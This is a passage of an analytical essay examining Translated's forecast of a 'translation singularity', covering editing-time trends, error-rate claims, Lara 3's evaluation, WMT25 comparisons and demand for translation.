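Translated has since put the argument differently. Its *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025) presents translation as a field that exposes AI's weaknesses earlier than most applications do, because every word has to keep its meaning. The benchmark supports this well. In one English sentence, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all put it into Czech with a feminine word for "nurses". The models usually had the ability to translate such examples but did not notice the difficulty. When the researchers showed them the checks in advance, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own checks first, it reached only 13%.

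Such sentences do test knowledge of the world, which Translated says translation requires. But ordinary texts contain few of them, and TTE is an average over ordinary texts. A system could bring that average down to the level for a colleague's translation and still mistranslate the example about the nurses.

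## Whether the trend has continued since 2022

The AI lab of Logrus Global, another translation company, objected almost at once to Trombetti's straight line. Its post, *The path to signularity is not linear*, responded to a SlatorCon talk in which he extended the line to 2028. The lab argued that each halving of an AI system's error rate takes far more resources than the one before, so editing time should fall more and more slowly and might never reach the target.

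As evidence, the lab compared two translation models that it had trained further on its own material, one with 7.6 million parameters and one from Meta with 4.7 billion. On hLEPOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation, the small model scored 0.49 and the large one, about 600 times its size, scored 0.60. This is weak evidence about progress over time, because the extra training alone raised each model's score by about 0.12, slightly more than the 0.11 gained from the larger size.

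Translated already accepted that each step costs more. Its hypothesis was that computing power, data and better algorithms grow fast enough to pay for it, and the lab didn't address that. The lab's better point was that many different curves would fit Trombetti's data, though this also undercuts its own certainty that the true curve bends. Three simple curves pass through both of his published averages, 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 in 2022:

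| If editing time falls by | Seconds per word in 2025 | Seconds per word in 2026 | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same number of seconds each year | 1.36 | 1.14 | about 2027 |
| the same percentage each year | 1.57 | 1.45 | about 2031 |
| ever smaller amounts, levelling off at 1 second | 1.68 | 1.59 | never (1.1 seconds in about 2040) |

Two endpoints aren't enough to tell which of these curves is right. Newer data could be enough, because by 2026 the straight line is 0.3 seconds below the next curve. Translated still treats Time to Edit (TTE) as its primary standard for translation quality, according to its *Reducing Post-Editing Time While Getting More from Machine Translation*. But it appears not to have published an average TTE since 2022, so the evidence on the trend since then consists of Trombetti's statements and other measures of quality.

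### From "next year" to the early 2030s

When Translated launched Lara in November 2024, the forecast became more optimistic. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Trombetti expected singularity by 2025, Fortune Italia also gave 2025, and Il Messaggero gave 2030. These dates come from summaries in a press review by Lara Translate (2025), which may be unreliable. According to one summary, Lara made half as many errors as top translators, but by Trombetti's own figures it made twice as many.

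Translated also planned to use 20 million hours of graphics-processor time in 2025, about 17 times as much as it had used to train Lara.

On 4 December 2025, Trombetti said that the editing-time curve had flattened after years of steady decline, the first slowdown since 2010. He was speaking at ai-PULSE, a Paris conference run by the French cloud company Scaleway. According to Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, this moved the projected date of the singularity to the early 2030s. Translated confirmed the slowdown in its own note on the talk and added that it was happening even as models grew larger and more expensive.

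Scaleway's account includes no seconds-per-word figures, so the size of the slowdown is unclear. A flat curve would never reach the target, so the new date implies some further progress. Reaching one second in 2032, for example, would take an average fall of 0.1 seconds a year from 2022, less than half the earlier pace. That date would be close to the constant-percentage curve and would return the forecast to the range of 2030 to 2035 that Trombetti gave in 2021. The comparison with 2010 must be based on a measure other than TTE, because Translated only settled on TTE in 2011.

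Trombetti had little commercial reason to announce a slowdown a year after launching Lara, which makes his statement more credible. But the statement did help him argue for DVPS, the EU-funded research project that his company leads.

### The limits he blamed

Trombetti attributed the slowdown to the models' design, not to a shortage of data or computing power. Most of today's language models are autoregressive transformers, which generate text one piece at a time, each based on those before it. He named three weaknesses of this design.

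One is tokenization, in which software cuts a text into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) before a model processes it. A badly placed cut can obscure what a word means or how it relates to similar words. Trombetti argued that this adds ambiguity that wasn't in the original text. The Last Translation Benchmark, the collection of texts on which current systems fail, suggests that this is a small part of the problem. Zouhar and colleagues applied the label for tokenization problems 39 times across its 3,456 examples, compared with 948 times for words with several meanings and 1,086 times for metaphors. Tokenization may also do damage that is harder to spot.

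He also said that these models can't reason and write at the same time. Reasoning models get around this by working through a problem before they produce the answer. Translated reports that Lara Think, its reasoning model, makes nearly half as many errors. But reasoning first takes longer, which is a problem for a definition of singularity that allows a machine only 500 milliseconds.

The remaining weakness is that the models learn only by imitating what people have already written, including past translations. They can't learn by trial and error what works better.

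Trombetti presented DVPS as the remedy for all three. It is meant to produce an open model that divides text differently, reasons in "latent space" (the numbers inside the network) without writing out each step, and keeps learning from experience while people use it. In the abstract of his talk *Translation and the limits of autoregressive transformers*, Trombetti (2025) described it as a way to go beyond today's architectures. The project runs for five years from 2025, so a forecast for the early 2030s leaves little time to turn its results into a product.

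The curve could also have flattened for reasons unrelated to the design of the models. If Translated still excludes unedited sentences, better MT may have kept the average from falling by increasing the number of sentences left out.

Slow adoption of large language models is another possible cause. *2025 in Review and the Year Ahead* (2025), a post on an industry blog that favours Lara, observed that these models had beaten older engines in research but not yet replaced them in production. Many organisations used a language model to refine an older engine's output. Translators in Matecat could use Lara from mid-December 2024, so this explanation depends on how quickly they switched. Translated could test this explanation by publishing TTE separately for each engine.

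### The optimism of 2026

Trombetti had changed his tone again by his 2026 interview with Pulse 2.0, in which he said, "The challenge isn't technological anymore." He expected to reach singularity "with our next model" and defined success as reaching it in all major language pairs by 2027 or 2028.

The interview refers to the announcement of Lara 3 in the past tense, so he or the editors finished the text after 30 July 2026. The "next model" is therefore most likely Lara 3's successor, but he doesn't name it. If he gave that answer before the announcement and updated others later, he could have meant Lara 3 itself. The years 2027 and 2028 are a goal that he didn't derive from new editing times.

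Part of the change comes from different definitions of singularity. In Scaleway's account of the Paris talk, it is the point when a translation needs no correction. In the interview, Trombetti went back to the easier comparison with a colleague's work. Machines could meet the easier standard in 2027 but not the stricter one until the 2030s.

Trombetti words his goal for 2027 or 2028 differently again, as "AI-assisted translation" of the same quality as top human translators working alone. Taken literally, this means a person working with a machine, which may already be achievable, given how well post-edited translations ranked in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. Trombetti may have meant translation by AI, but meeting the literal goal would not show whether machines can match people by themselves.

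The definitions don't explain why he stopped describing the problem as technological. Lara 3's training addresses only one of the weaknesses he named in Paris, the reliance on imitation. Translated reports no change to tokenization or to how the model reasons. If Lara 3 is as good as the company reports, imitation was probably a bigger obstacle than the architecture, and waiting for DVPS is less important than he suggested.

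### Lara's error rate

Translated's error counts appear to have improved much faster than its editing times. In 2022 the company put raw machine output at about 50 Errors per Thousand (EPT), and in November 2024 it announced an EPT of 2.4 for Lara. If both figures belonged to the same series, errors would have fallen by 95% in two years.

The other figures Trombetti gave at the launch make that hard to believe. According to Startupbusiness, he put machine translation at 11 errors a year earlier, the average professional at 14.6 and the best translators at 1.2. By those numbers, machines were already better than the average professional in 2023, about a year after the company reported 50 errors for machines and 10 for a professional's corrected version.

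EPT also depends on how reviewers count errors. They classify each error and usually give it points for severity, according to Translated's *Machine Translation Post-Editing*. If a thousand words contain ten minor errors and two major ones, the EPT is 12 when every error counts once, but 20 when a major error counts five times. The score also depends on the choice of texts, languages and reviewers, none of which the company specified when it announced Lara's 2.4.

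Lara's 2.4 errors per thousand words would also have met the company's internal standard for singularity, which was fewer than five minor errors. Yet Translated claimed only that Lara approached the quality of top professionals. Either the company had changed how it counted errors, or it had raised its target to match the best translators, who make 1.2. The two EPT figures therefore can't show how fast MT improved.

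### How good Lara 3 is

Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) describes a comparison of Lara 3 with Google Translate, DeepL and two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, saw the five translations side by side without knowing which system had produced each one. Each translator marked every translation as good or bad for its intended professional use, and a translation passed if at least two of the three marked it good.

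Lara 3 had the highest pass rate on public texts from WMT25, the 2025 edition of the annual MT conference, but its lead over the two general-purpose models was small. Its lead was larger on business texts about travel, technology and finance, where it came first in all 21 languages tested. Translated (2026) attributes the larger lead to Lara's ability to adapt to a customer's terminology and style. That ability is useful to customers, but it doesn't mean that Lara is much better at translating unfamiliar texts.

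Blind judgments by several professionals are a good way to compare systems. The test has weaknesses, though, some of which the company warns its own customers about:

- It recommends at least 1,000 segments per language pair, but its business test used 200 English sentences for each language. With 200 sentences, a pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way.
- It gives a total of about 16,800 translated sentences. That fits four systems (200 × 21 × 4), although it describes five.
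- It lists reliance on public test sets such as WMT as a common mistake, because they don't predict how a system will handle a company's own texts.

Translated also chose the reviewers from its own network, and earlier corrections by its professional reviewers had shaped the automatic judge used to train Lara 3. The model may therefore have learned this network's preferences as well as general quality. That would still be useful for TTE, since people in this network edit Translated's translations. The company has published Lara 3's WMT25 translations, so outsiders can check at least that part of the test.

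The test's most important limitation for the forecast is that it included no human translations. It can show that Lara 3 beats other machine translation systems, but not how close it is to a professional translator or whether progress has sped up again. Translated called Lara 3 the largest improvement between two generations of Lara, but that compares only two upgrades.

The speed and cost results are more directly relevant because Trombetti's definition also requires translations to be fast and cheap. Lara 3 processed 23 times as many characters per second as Fable 5, and 3.75 times as many for the same money. Its cost advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was only 13%.

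### Independent tests

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared machine translations directly with human ones. It used deliberately difficult texts, and human evaluators marked errors in the translations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15 language pairs that had one. The human translation was in the top group in only six of those pairs.

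The results varied by language. Gemini scored 83 out of 100 from English into Russian, compared with 71 for the human translation, but only 78 into Icelandic, where the human translation scored 88. Professionals produced the human translations, but these had not necessarily been checked as carefully as a published book or legal document would be.

WMT25 provides less evidence about the languages in Translated's chart. It covered only two of the six, German (translated from Czech) and Italian (with no human translation for comparison). Italian was also one of the hardest target languages, and the best systems scored about 79 on it. Across all languages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation of most passages, but even the best single system often did not. This supports the idea behind Lara 3's training, because a model that generates several versions can improve a lot if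 a reliable judge picks the right one.

Finding such a judge is difficult. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in nearly all of WMT25's automatic rankings but did considerably worse with human evaluators, possibly because its developers had used similar automatic judges to train it. Zouhar and colleagues found a related problem in the Last Translation Benchmark. An AI judge told exactly which mistake to look for ranked the systems much as people did (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement fell to 0.35 when AI judges received only general instructions. Lara 3's judge may do better because it draws on professional corrections, but it too has to find errors without knowing in advance what they are.

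On the benchmark, Lara did about as well as Google Translate and far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas in Translated's own test Lara 3 did better than both. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark uses unusually hard texts and probably tested an older version of Lara. The benchmark's organisers accept new submissions, so Translated could submit Lara 3 to find out how it does.

None of these tests can replace the missing editing times. WMT changes its languages and makes its texts harder from year to year, so its scores don't form a continuous series. Errors in the human reference translations can also change how automatic scores rank systems. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in the references with wrong ones, up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems switched order. According to *In the Blind* (2026), human evaluators still marked 561,481 errors, almost half of them major, across 48 systems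 in the 2026 edition of WMT. That total includes weak systems, so it doesn't show how many errors the best ones make.

The independent results support Trombetti's claim that machines are close to ordinary professional quality in many languages. They can't confirm that editing time is still falling in a straight line, and his own December 2025 statement is evidence that it isn't.

### The demand for translation

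When he launched Lara, Trombetti repeated his forecast that demand would reach a hundred times more machine translation and ten times more human translation. Industry revenue shows no sign of a boom in professional work so far. On SlatorPod's *#284 Market Reality Check, RWS-Cohere, Data-for-AI, GlobalComix*, Slator's analysts concluded that higher total revenue in their 2026 index of language companies did not reflect real market growth. A few large companies accounted for most of the increase, often through acquisitions, while many others reported lower revenue.

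Revenue growth can understate growth in the amount of text translated. If the price per word halves, the same revenue pays for twice as many words. But for the number of words to grow tenfold on flat revenue, prices would have to fall by 90%. Translated's own revenue grew by about 17% a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost 15 years.

Supporters of the forecast point to the amount of text that nobody translates. *2025 in Review and the Year Ahead* cites CSA Research estimates that machines already handle 99% of all translation, and that people and machines together translate only a tiny fraction of the text produced each day. The post forecasts a hundredfold increase in demand for translation. This leaves room for much more machine translation, but most of the untranslated text may not be worth paying a professional to translate.

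The forecast also has no firm deadline. The 2022 prediction that the increase would come "soon" looks wrong for human translation, but under the version that ties the increase to the singularity, it isn't due yet.
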